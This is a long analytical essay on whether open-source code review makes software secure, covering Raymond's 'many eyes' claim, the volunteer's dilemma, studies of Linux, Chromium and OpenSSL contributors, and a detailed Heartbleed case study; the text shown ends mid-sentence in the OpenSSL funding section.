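# Volunteer Security Work in Open-Source Software and What It Suggests for Open-Weight AI Models

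## The claim that many eyes find all bugs

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute under its licence. Web servers, phones and encryption libraries depend on it. Volunteers, meaning people whom no employer, grant or contract pays for the work, wrote much of it and still maintain some of it. Its advocates have long held that openness makes it secure, because anyone can inspect the code and many people will. Some people now similarly expect outsiders to test open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and to find and repair harmful behaviour. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how the older claim has fared, who did the work behind it, and who paid them.

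The claim comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay that Eric Raymond, a programmer and early advocate of open source, first presented in 1997 and published as a book in 1999. Its best-known sentence is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A shallow bug is one that somebody will find easy. Raymond called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and ran its development in the open.

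### A rule about debugging

The line "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" comes from the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, in which Raymond tried to work out why Torvalds's habits succeeded. Around 1991 Torvalds sometimes released more than one kernel a day. Raymond concluded that Torvalds was maximizing the hours other people spent debugging, even if that made the kernel less stable. Raymond's fuller version of the line is that, given "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base" (beta-testers try out unfinished versions), somebody will quickly characterize almost every problem, and the fix will be "obvious to someone".

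Raymond's first wording had a single person understanding the problem. Torvalds objected that the person who understands and fixes a bug is usually not the one who first pins it down, and he thought finding it was the bigger challenge. Raymond accepted the correction and built on it. Programmers who write a system together have to coordinate with one another, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the headcount. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A hundred bug hunters need only a hundred lines of communication, because each one deals only with a coordinating developer. So debugging, in his phrase, "is parallelizable". More users also test the program in more ways, and each co-developer has slightly different tools and habits, which makes it more likely that a bug one of them can't work out is obvious to another.

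Raymond offered Linux as evidence. He argued that if Linus's Law were false, a system so complex and worked on by so many people should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This is an inference from one successful project, and it concerns bugs that make a system crash.

The chapter does not discuss security, and its claim about debugging does not easily extend to it. A program can do everything its users ask and still contain a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use. In *Open Source and Security*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) wrote that security has nothing to do with functionality and concluded that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw. The second claim is too strong, since an odd crash sometimes leads a user to a vulnerability. But ordinary users, whom Raymond's law counts among its eyeballs, mostly notice what breaks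 for them.

### How it became a claim about security

On 14 April 2000, news services reported that Microsoft programmers had put a back door, a hidden way in, into the company's FrontPage web server software, where it had apparently been since 1996. Within a day, Eric Raymond wrote in *Microsoft -- Designed for Insecurity* (2000) that Apache, the open-source server then running over 60% of websites, would "never" have one like it. He argued that tens of thousands of webmasters had the source code and many of them read the changes in each new release, though he gave no count of those who did, so a back door would be unlikely to last four days. He also argued that would-be attackers know many defenders will be looking, even if not all are, and that this limits what they can try.

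Three days after the column, Raymond reported in *Designed for Insecurity -- reprised* (2000) that one of the people who said they had found the back door had retracted the claim, and that a misconfigured server might have been the cause. He maintained that his general point still stood. In 2001 he wrote on the site of LWN, a Linux news outlet, that peer review of open code was the only reliable way to verify security software.

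Vendors adopted the idea. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, commissioned a paper from the security firm TruSecure with a section on the "many eyeballs" theory, according to which a system "will be more secure when you can inspect the code". In 2006, a Microsoft employee criticized that sentence on the company's security blog. He objected that being able to inspect code does not mean that anyone inspects it. He also noted that Raymond's fuller version calls only for many testers and enough developers, and never mentions reading code. Microsoft competed with Red Hat and had an obvious interest in the answer, but that doesn't invalidate his example. He compared a hypothetical open project with five core developers and about 20 co-developing users to a closed one with 50 developers and 50 testers, each with 500 active users. Nobody would expect the open project to find and fix more bugs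 simply because it is open.

Despite the objections, some people continued to read Linus's law as a claim about security. In 2018, eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* described it as a doctrine that some had used for nearly two decades to explain why open source should be safer.

### From a finding to a release

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the project releases a fix and people install it. The finder alone decides whether to report the flaw, either privately to the people who run the project or openly on its bug tracker, and someone who wants to exploit it will keep quiet. Once a flaw is reported, the maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes into the project and publish its releases, triage it by deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do about it.

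Anyone may write the fix, including the person who found the bug, but only a maintainer can accept it and publish the release that contains it. The release usually comes with an announcement and a CVE number, which identifies a publicly known vulnerability in a shared catalogue. It is then up to everyone downstream to update, including Linux distributions that package the software, firms that ship it inside their products, and administrators who run it. The project itself, called upstream, cannot make any of them do so.

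Raymond's argument about parallel work applies to reporting flaws and writing patches, which a crowd can do, but not to triaging reports or accepting patches. As he said, each new bug hunter needs to communicate only with the coordinating developer, but that developer must then handle what all of them send. The licence lets anyone get around a slow maintainer by copying the code and repairing the copy, though the repair then reaches only the people who switch to it.

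Openness makes software safer only if four conditions hold. Somebody has to look at the relevant code with security in mind. That person needs the skill to recognize the flaw. A maintainer needs the time and authority to act on the report. And users have to install the fix.

All four failed in the case of Mailman, an open-source program for running mailing lists. John Viega, who wrote the faulty code before he knew much about security, described the case in Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* in 2000. For three years, Mailman had a handful of holes that could let an attacker into the underlying operating system. Anyone with a text-search tool and a little security knowledge could have found them in seconds. People downloaded and installed the program thousands of times, but nobody reported the holes. Viega found them himself after he began studying security. The fixes then took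 many months because security was not the core team's most immediate concern. Red Hat shipped the flawed version in one of its products until the week his article came out.

He also explained why readers had missed so much. People tend to read the part of the source they want to change, and someone adding a feature is seldom thinking about attacks. Messy code and unfashionable programming languages put readers off. He wrote that a proper security review is complex and boring, and that many experts avoid it.

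The claim's defenders concede some of this. In *Understanding Linus's Law for open source security*, Kenlon (2021) wrote that asking open-source users when they last reviewed any code gets anything from a blank stare to an embarrassed murmur. He responded by listing people who do get to know the code: developers who must learn it to extend it, packagers preparing it for a Linux distribution, system administrators, bug triagers, and security researchers. The list is fair, but it best describes popular software, and Kenlon granted that nobody knows how many eyeballs are "enough".

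The 2017 article *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code* points out that few people are qualified to review code in fields such as cryptography, however many can download it. Finding a bug also doesn't ensure that everyone installs the fix. Nearly two weeks after the 2014 announcement of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, researchers thought that more than a million web servers might still be open to attack, according to *Heartbleed highlights a contradiction in the web*, a New York Times report syndicated in Business Standard.

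### Two small models

The difference between people who could look and people who do can be put in a formula. Suppose k people really review a piece of code, and each finds a given flaw with probability p, independently of the others. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one reviewer finds the flaw | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 30 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
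|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The calculation doesn't include the number of users, so a program with a million users and three reviewers belongs in the column for three reviewers. Skill does matter, because it affects p. A reader who has never heard of a kind of flaw has a p near zero for it, and a thousand such readers add almost nothing to the chance of finding it.

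The formula overestimates how many flaws a crowd will find because it treats reviewers as independent. Reviewers who learned the same habits from the same textbooks will tend to miss the same flaws. If 30% of flaws fall in a blind spot that all reviewers share, detection can never exceed 70%, however large k becomes. Viega's account of wu-ftpd, a file-transfer server of fewer than 8,000 lines, suggests that reviewers do share blind spots. Hackers and security auditors had examined the code many times, yet several subtle flaws remained in it for years. An analysis tool did flag one of them, but the researchers studied the code for a couple of days, decided that nobody could exploit the flaw, and learned over a year later that they had been wrong.

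What decides k? The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game that fits the Mailman story rather well. There are n people. If at least one of them acts, everybody gains b. Acting costs the person who does it c, which is less than b. Everyone would rather somebody else did it, and if nobody does, all lose. Let q be the probability that any one person does not act, the same for all. In equilibrium each person must be indifferent between acting and waiting:

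1. Acting yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b if any of the other n − 1 people acts, so on average b(1 − q^(n−1)).
2. Setting the two equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, hence q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
3. Nobody acts with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2), two people each act 80% of the time, and the job goes undone in 4% of cases. With ten people, each acts about 16% of the time, and the job goes undone in about 17% of cases. Larger groups do worse, though the share of cases in which the job goes undone levels off near 20% as n grows. The expected number of volunteers is about 1.6 whether the group has two people, ten, or ten thousand. In this game, therefore, the size of the user base does not increase k, which the detection formula depends on.

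The model assumes that players are unpaid, identical and unable to coordinate, and that a single act is enough. The last assumption suits a flaw as easy as Mailman's, but hard flaws need several reviewers, which makes the dilemma worse. The other assumptions matter more because real projects break them. The game also has n lopsided equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the rest never do. Diekmann (1993) noted that players usually cannot reach these without coordination, which a project can provide by naming a maintainer or hiring a reviewer. Pay lowers c, and so does enjoyment. Raymond's account of Linux relies on enjoyment, since he says Torvalds kept his developers "stimulated and rewarded", with some prospect of glory. The dilemma disappears when c falls to zero or below, which may well be true of writing a visible improvement but, going by Viega's description, is not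 true of security review.

Economists have since studied variants of the game, with mixed results on whether larger groups do better. In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012), only one of the people who volunteer has to do the work, yet the chance that nobody acts still rises with the number of players. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha 2020) assumes that people dislike unknown odds. In that version, a small group may do worse as it grows, but in larger groups somebody always acts, because some members always volunteer while others never do. Experimenters have also seen this split in the laboratory, and open-source projects seem to have a similar one.

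The security of a shared library has the same structure as Diekmann's collective good. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Joshua Kroll made this connection after Heartbleed in Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security*. They attributed what they called an "eyeball shortage" to free-riding, which means using a shared good without contributing to its upkeep.

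### The early debate

In *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), Robert Glass called Linus's law a fallacy because research on code inspection had found that, beyond two to four reviewers, extra readers turned up new bugs at a much lower rate. Given the table, this objection is weaker than it sounds. When each reviewer has a good chance of finding a flaw, the first few find most of them. At 30% each, four reviewers catch 76% of flaws and a fifth adds only seven points. When the chance is 1%, it takes 230 reviewers to reach 90%, and the hundredth still adds a little over a third of what the first did. Glass's finding holds for trained inspectors reading code closely, but subtle security flaws may be closer to the 1% case, where more reviewers do help, provided they actually read the code.

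Schneier had the best case for openness, and it came from cryptography. In 1999 the United States government was choosing a new encryption standard from five public candidates, and he expected the world's best cryptographers to spend thousands of hours evaluating them, which no company could afford to pay for. Microsoft, by contrast, had designed its own protocol for private networks in secret. After Microsoft made the design public, Schneier's firm published its flaws in 1998, and Microsoft posted fixes. But he drew two warnings from this experience. Publishing code does not mean that people will examine it, and he said he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that no one had ever evaluated. Flaws also need prompt fixing once someone finds them. Perhaps his most useful point is that cryptographers do this work because they can publish papers about what they find, a reward few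 people get for auditing a mailing-list manager.

Attackers can read open-source code too. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under idealized conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. In the standard model of software reliability, flaws turn up at a rate of K/t after t hours of testing, for some constant K. Suppose that hiding the source makes flaws ten times harder to find. The defenders' t hours then count for only t/10, so someone with the source would find the remaining flaws at a rate of 10K/t. But the attacker also lacks the source and works ten times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t. On this reasoning, whether open or closed code is safer depends on how real projects differ from the ideal.

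Real projects depart from the symmetry between attackers and defenders in at least one way that favours attackers. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender who finds the same flaw needs a maintainer to fix it and users to update. The symmetry also assumes that defenders are testing at all. Viega didn't think this justified secrecy. Holes in commercial products showed him that attackers can find flaws without the source code, only more slowly, and he thought the benefits of publishing it were much larger than the harms, though he believed people had overrated them.

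After Heartbleed, Raymond told the New York Times, "There weren't any eyeballs." He blamed mismatched incentives, because firms build OpenSSL into their products but earn nothing directly by maintaining it. This explanation concedes that nobody was looking but leaves the law itself intact. He also wrote a fuller defence, which DesdeLinux's *With many glances, all mistakes will be obvious* summarizes. He argued that critics focus on the bug they can see and ignore the worse ones that probably lie undiscovered in comparable closed code, whose makers publish no record of defects. By many eyes he had meant diverse assumptions more than large numbers, so a few people who think differently can do better than a large group with the same blind spot. He also argued that open projects ship fixes faster because nobody there is trying to earn money from upgrades.

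The point about diversity is sound, since diverse reviewers are less likely to share blind spots. The comparison with closed software is harder to assess. If outsiders cannot know how many flaws proprietary code contains, neither its critics nor Raymond can say that it contains more. In Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source is Safer*, the journalist Bruce Byfield adds that explaining every missed bug by saying there were too few eyes is circular, because no bug could then count against the law. Avoiding this requires counting reviewers separately from bugs, which researchers have tried to do across many projects.

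## What studies of many projects have measured

Nobody records everyone who reads a piece of code, so researchers count the people whose involvement is recorded. Some have counted the developers who changed a file, and others have counted the reviewers who checked a change or the people whom a project credited with reporting a flaw. These counts leave out anyone who read the code, found nothing and left no record.

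### Developers per file

If Linus's law holds for security, files with more developers should have fewer vulnerabilities. The opposing view is that having too many developers makes code less secure. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested both ideas on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Meneely and Williams (2010) added 18 months of newly discovered kernel vulnerabilities and two more projects: PHP, a programming language for websites, and Wireshark, a program that records and analyses network traffic.

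Meneely's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), describes the procedure. For each source file changed in the 16 months before the kernel's release (24 months for the other two projects), the researchers counted the developers who had changed it. Using reports up to February 2010, they marked a file as vulnerable if someone later patched a security flaw that had been there at release.

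| Project | Developers | Files studied | Files with a known flaw | Average developers per file without a known flaw | Average developers per file with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 557 | 10,454 | 284 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| PHP | 84 | 776 | 44 | 1 | 6 |
| Wireshark | 19 | 2,541 | 67 | 3 | 6 |

In all three projects, vulnerable files had more developers than other files. Among kernel files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% had a known flaw, against 2.9% of the rest. But there were only about 60 such files, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the vulnerable ones. Lowering the threshold to four developers flags 53% of the vulnerable files, but only about one flagged file in nine has a known flaw.

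Another of Meneely's measures fits Raymond's view better. Meneely drew a network that connected two developers if they had changed the same file in the same month, and looked for files that linked otherwise separate groups. Those files were also more likely to be vulnerable. He took this as a reason for the groups to work together more, which is roughly what Raymond would have advised.

The main weakness is that these studies counted people who wrote code. A developer who changes a file may notice an old flaw but may also add a new one. Meneely and other colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that had contributed to them. According to the abstract in *Publications*, a list of Meneely's work at the Rochester Institute of Technology, a change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to that code. A file with many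 developers has had many newcomers. The pace at which they arrive may also matter. When Meneely and two co-authors followed a Cisco networking product for five years, steady team growth was followed by better quality, and accelerating growth by worse quality.

### Reviewers in Chromium

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser, keeps records of who reviewed which code. These records come closer to Raymond's idea of people looking at other people's code. Meneely and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews, 185,948 commits (recorded changes to the code) and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review a fix for a vulnerability.

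In the detection formula, each reviewer has a probability p of finding a given flaw. The Chromium result suggests that p varies a lot with experience and that adding reviewers with a low p achieves little. It's also unclear how often the reviewers were looking for security flaws. *A Security Perspective on Code Review* examined the history of 114 security issues that Chromium had registered and 71 that review had missed, and found that only about 1% of the reviewers' comments in those cases addressed security.

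Another Chromium study, by Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015), bears on whether a law about bugs also applies to vulnerabilities. They compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities over five releases. Bugs found before a release only weakly predicted the vulnerabilities found after it, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities for their size. A crowd that is good at fixing ordinary bugs may therefore not be concentrating on the files where security problems are most common.

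Chromium is a weak test of volunteer review, since Google leads the project and pays many of the people on it. The study also did not assign reviewers to files at random, so a project that sends its riskiest changes to more reviewers would produce the same pattern even if every reviewer helped.

### Why crowded files look worse

The link between more developers and more known flaws probably doesn't mean that developers cause the flaws. Complicated code is harder to get right and also needs more people to work on it. Important code attracts more developers and more attackers, who then find more of its flaws.

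Suppose that, without extra developers, complicated files would have a 20% chance of containing a known flaw and simple files a 1% chance. Suppose also that only the complicated files attract many developers, and that the extra developers halve the risk. Then 10% of the files with many developers would contain a known flaw, ten times the rate for simple files. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that extra developers make files less secure, even though in this example they prevented half the flaws in the complicated files.

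Accounting for file size, as the Chromium researchers did, removes only part of the problem, because a long file that draws menus still differs from an equally long one that decodes data from untrusted sources. Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) examined 28 measures of complexity, code change and developer activity in Firefox and the Red Hat kernel. In both projects, 24 of the 28 distinguished vulnerable files from the rest. When so many of these measures are associated with vulnerability, it's hard to attribute it to the number of developers in particular.

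These studies give reason to doubt that a large number of contributors is evidence that code is secure, though they don't show that having more people look at the code does harm.

### Open and closed packages

In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared 17 widely used software packages, eight open source and nine closed. He matched them by purpose, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer, the Apache web server with Microsoft's, and OpenOffice with Microsoft Office. He took their security flaws from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVE entries, and checked by hand whether the vendor had issued a patch for each.

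In Schryen's comparison, the typical open package had a median severity score of 5.7 out of 10, and the typical closed one 6.8. Highly severe flaws made up 30% of flaws in the typical open package and 46% in the typical closed one. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06). Open projects left a median of 17.6% of published flaws unpatched, against 30.4% for closed ones, but the closed packages varied widely. Microsoft left 4% unpatched in Office 2003 and 66% in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open, although open development seemed to prevent what he called "extremely bad" patching.

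He found no significant difference, but his data fit a modest advantage for open source about as well as they fit none. With eight packages in one group and nine in the other, the statistical test could detect only large differences, and both severity measures favoured open source. He also chose the packages himself, and counted a flaw as unpatched whenever he could find no record of a patch.

The number of published flaws can be misleading. Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 came out within a week of each other in October 2006. By early 2009 the database listed 167 flaws for Firefox 2 and 74 for Internet Explorer 7, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had left 34 of its flaws unpatched and Microsoft had left 49.

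### What a count of known flaws measures

The detection formula explains why such counts mislead. If k people search a program that contains F flaws, the expected number of known flaws is

F × [1 − (1 − p)^k].

Suppose two programs have 100 flaws each and p is 1%. If 100 people search the first, about 63 of its flaws become known and 37 stay hidden. If three people search the second, about three become known and 97 stay hidden. Assuming the known flaws get fixed, the second program has more than twice as many left for an attacker to use, even though its count of known flaws makes it look about twenty times safer. The count depends on both F and k, so an outsider who sees only the count can't work out either one.

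Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another Apache project. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more flaws bring in more people, or that more people find more flaws. Walden, who studied OpenSSL after Heartbleed, concluded that a low count of vulnerabilities may simply mean people aren't looking very hard for them. The rise in reports in 2026, when AI tools began searching a great deal of code, could likewise reflect more flaws or more searching.

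This problem affects all the studies above, because they can label a file or program as vulnerable only after somebody has found the flaw. Meneely acknowledged this by calling files without a known vulnerability "neutral" instead of safe.

### How long flaws survive

Studies can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring how long a flaw stays in the code before someone finds it. This measure also tests Raymond's law more directly, since he claimed that a large enough crowd would characterize almost every problem quickly.

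Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. They followed 15 versions over 7.5 years and worked out when each reported vulnerability had entered the code. Of the reported flaws, 62% predated the first version studied, as did 61% of the lines of code. Schryen cites their estimate that these old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and thinks it seems to refute Raymond. The estimate is a minimum because the flaws were already in the code when the study began.

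A median of 2.6 years is long for a project that makes a point of auditing, but Ozment and Schechter also found strong statistical evidence of a decline over time, which they interpreted as security improving with age. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD (1998–2020) and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both projects became less vulnerable, although the researchers cautioned that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. The improvement seems to come from people gradually cleaning up old code.

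Searching may not noticeably reduce the stock of flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If so, finding and fixing them would do little to improve the software. Schryen's data are consistent with this, since published flaws accumulated at a steady pace in 12 of his 17 packages. But a growing number of searchers could also keep the pace steady while the stock shrinks, and his data don't include the amount of searching. Rescorla also argued against publishing flaws, because he thought it very unlikely that an attacker would independently find the same one. Ozment later found that people did tend to rediscover the same flaws in OpenBSD, which makes removing them more worthwhile.

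Estimates for broader sets of software are longer. A 2020 report by GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, put the typical time before disclosure at about four years. GitHub sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figure also isn't directly comparable with OpenBSD's, because the OpenBSD researchers measured from the first version they studied.

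*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) tracked how vulnerability lifetimes changed in large projects including Chromium and Linux. On a mailing list, Dana (2024) quoted the paper's finding that lifetimes rose in both projects, with larger swings in Chromium. The study found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities than before. It also found that vulnerabilities were on average younger than the surrounding code, and that in some projects the gap was widening. This fits the idea that long-surviving code is safer, though it could also mean that people search new code harder.

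A rise in the average lifetime of flaws may not mean that security is getting worse, because only flaws that somebody has found have a measurable lifetime. A project that audits its oldest code will turn up ten-year-old flaws, so its average will go up in the year its security improves. If a project ignores its old code, it will find mostly recent flaws and its average will be misleadingly low. Measured lifetimes therefore also depend on how people search, though they do show that a flaw can sit in public code for years before anybody reports it.

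More recent evidence on bug lifetimes is weaker. *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a blog post by the venture firm Pebblebed on 125,000 kernel bugs, recommends that developers keep long-term ownership of the code they write because this could shorten bug lifetimes considerably. The Apache result about newcomers makes this plausible, but a company's blog post deserves less weight than the academic studies.

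### Who reports them

For *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues collected 5,648 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's software. They identified at least one reporter for 84% of them, for a total of 2,193 reporters, including some teams and organizations.

Overall, about 20% of the reporters made about 80% of the reports. The split varied between projects, as did the role of bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders for reporting valid flaws.

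| Project | Vulnerabilities | Concentration of reports | Share linked to a bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 2,566 | 28% of reporters made 72% | 0–2% |
| Mozilla | 2,195 | 22% made 78% | 27–55% |
| PHP | 638 | 30% made 70% | 22–33% |
| Apache web server | 249 | 41% made 59% | 6% |

The lower bounty figure counts confirmed payments. The higher one counts every flaw from a reporter who had ever received a payment.

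These results support both sides of the argument. A small core finds most of the flaws, much as in the lopsided versions of the volunteer's dilemma. But these projects also have the crowd Raymond described. In the kernel and Mozilla, roughly half of each year's reporters were new, some 40 to 90 people a year. Only 35% of the human reporters had ever contributed code to any of the four projects, so most were outsiders who had come to look for flaws.

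The reporters aren't mainly volunteers, however. Around half of all reports came from people who gave an affiliation. Mozilla's own staff reported 33% of its flaws, and Google, the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 and Red Hat were prominent among the kernel's reporters. Many other kernel reporters had no known affiliation, and the researchers thought they might be volunteers. Some probably were, but others may have left out their employer's name.

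The core group of reporters also changes over time. Among each project's ten most productive reporters, the median time between first and latest report was more than eight years at Mozilla but only three for the kernel. Only 83 of the more than 2,000 reporters had reported flaws in more than one project. Of the 18 people with more than 20 kernel reports, 13 concentrated on one category of flaw, usually weaknesses in security measures such as permissions.

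Specialization helps to explain a result from Maillart and colleagues (2017), who studied bug bounty programmes. A researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls quickly, so the program's owner gains more by attracting new researchers than by retaining existing ones. Someone who has already tried their favourite techniques will mostly repeat themselves, while a newcomer brings different ones. This is the best evidence for Raymond's view that it matters to have a diverse group of people examining the code. But the researchers in this study were searching for vulnerabilities and hoping to get paid, and the owners had already arranged to receive their reports.

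Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledged limits to their study. They studied four of the largest and longest-lived open projects, and assumed that whoever got credit for a flaw had found it. Their data also include only successful searches. A project with ten reporters may have had ten people looking or ten thousand, and knowing which would tell us a good deal about how shallow its bugs are.

### What remains untested

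Of the four conditions for openness to make software safer, researchers have learned the most about the reviewer's skill. In Chromium, reviewers' experience with earlier vulnerabilities was associated with safer files, but the number of reviewers was not. Researchers have mostly inferred whether anyone looks at code with security in mind from the flaws that were found. The 1% figure for Chromium review comments is one of the few direct observations.

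The evidence on maintainers is weaker. Schryen identified unpatched flaws but couldn't tell whether the people responsible lacked time, lacked authority or had decided the flaws weren't worth fixing. None of these studies measured how many hours triage and repair took. Their data end at the report or the patch, so they also don't show whether users installed the fix.

A small library that one or two people maintain, and that much of the internet depends on, would also be missing from all of these samples. Schryen left out rarely used packages because they have too few published flaws to analyse, and the 2021 study covered four famous projects. Even Wireshark, the smallest of Meneely's three, had 19 developers.

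## Heartbleed: a flaw in a library with one full-time developer

OpenSSL was the kind of small project these samples miss. It is an open-source library that programmers build into other software to encrypt traffic with TLS (formerly SSL), the protocol that secures web pages, email and much else. The project started in 1998. By 2014 the web servers Apache and Nginx used it, as did mail servers, phones, printers and firewalls. In an advisory of 7 April 2014, OpenSSL (2014) announced that a missing check could let anyone who connected to a machine read up to 64 kilobytes of its memory. An engineer at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, named the flaw Heartbleed.

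### How the bug worked

When a connection goes quiet, neither computer can easily tell whether the other is still there. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) specifies a short message for checking this. The message consists of a one-byte type, a two-byte field giving the payload's length, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver has to send back an exact copy of the payload.

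Suppose a client sends the word "bird" and correctly gives its length as 4. The message is 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 bytes long, and the server copies four bytes and returns "bird". Now suppose an attacker sends the same message but gives the length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. OpenSSL's code never compared the stated length with the message's actual size, so it started at the "b" and copied 65,535 bytes into its reply. The first 20 were the word and its padding, and the other 65,515 were whatever the program had stored next to them in memory.

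The leaked memory could contain nothing useful, another user's password, or the site's private key, which would let the attacker impersonate the site. Attackers couldn't choose which data they received, but they could repeat the request as often as they liked. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for other sites, set up a vulnerable server and invited people to steal its key. One researcher needed 2.5 million requests and another needed 100,000, according to Communications of the ACM.

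Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, added the repair in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*. With the repair, the server drops a message if 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 is more than the number of bytes received. For the honest message, the sum is 23, which equals the number of bytes received, so the server answers. For the attacker's message, the sum is 65,554, so the server drops it. The specification already required receivers to discard any message whose stated length is too large, but the faulty code left out this check. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote that code, had also co-written the rule.

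### Who wrote it, who missed it and who found it

Seggelmann wrote the heartbeat code in 2011, as a doctoral student in Münster. Henson reviewed it and added it to the project on 31 December. His entry, *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats* (Henson 2011), lists only one reviewer, "steve". OpenSSL released the code in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012, with heartbeats switched on by default.

Bruce Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* described Seggelmann, who wrote the flawed code, as one of the project's unpaid volunteers. Seggelmann's own account, which his later employer Deutsche Telekom published as *'Heartbleed' developer talks about the error in OpenSSL programming*, said that he was working on a university research project and passing on the fixes and features that came out of it. Schneier's description may therefore be only partly right, since the university or a grant may have paid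 him.

Neel Mehta, of Google's security team, discovered the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April engineers at Codenomicon found the flaw independently and then reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. Once the OpenSSL team heard that two groups had found the flaw, they decided to release the fix that Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller, both of Google according to Wikipedia, had prepared.

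| Step | Who did it | Who paid them |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the feature | Robin Seggelmann | Possibly his university or a grant |
| Reviewing it | Stephen Henson | Nobody directly; he lived on consulting contracts |
| Finding the flaw | Neel Mehta; engineers at Codenomicon | Google; Codenomicon |
| Writing the fix | Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller | Google |
| Releasing it | The OpenSSL team | For the most part, nobody |
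| Installing it | Administrators of the affected machines | Mostly their employers |

This partly supports Raymond's law, since outsiders found the flaw and the fix was as obvious as he had predicted. TechSpot's *German programmer who inadvertently introduced the Heartbleed bug admits oversight* reported that Seggelmann himself argued the discovery showed the power of open source. But the people who found and fixed the flaw worked for two companies with security staff, and were not users who happened to be reading the code.

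The flaw sat in the code for about 2.2 years before Mehta found it, which was not unusually long. The old flaws that Ozment and Schechter studied in OpenBSD went undiscovered for a median of at least 2.6 years. Heartbleed was unusual in how many machines it affected, but having so many users did not lead anyone to find it sooner.

The two discoveries came 12 days apart, after two years in which no one reported the flaw. Schneier called this an odd coincidence. It is a counterexample to Rescorla's view that two people are very unlikely to find the same flaw independently. The timing also made it easier to believe that an attacker had found the flaw first.

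### Money and people before April 2014

Steve Marquess ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation, the legal entity that raised money for the project. Shortly after the disclosure, he wrote a post about the foundation's finances, which Zeus News reprinted. The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and earned the rest of its revenue from support contracts and consulting. Its gross revenue had not passed $1 million in any of the five years since its creation.

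Its consulting rate was $250 an hour, so a year's donations would have bought eight hours of work. The programmer Poul-Henning Kamp, assuming a lower rate, estimated about 20 hours. Kamp's *Quality Software Costs Money* put the code at more than half a million lines, while The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) gave 429,699. By either count, donations paid for almost none of the upkeep.

Consulting brought in far more, but customers paid for specific work, such as a new feature or a version for an unusual system. Marquess wrote that, with few exceptions, the contracts did not fund managing releases, reviewing code or improving security. For over a decade, agencies of the US Department of Defense had paid to have part of OpenSSL validated under FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for cryptographic software. Marquess thought this work did nothing for the quality of OpenSSL itself and took scarce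 people away from it.

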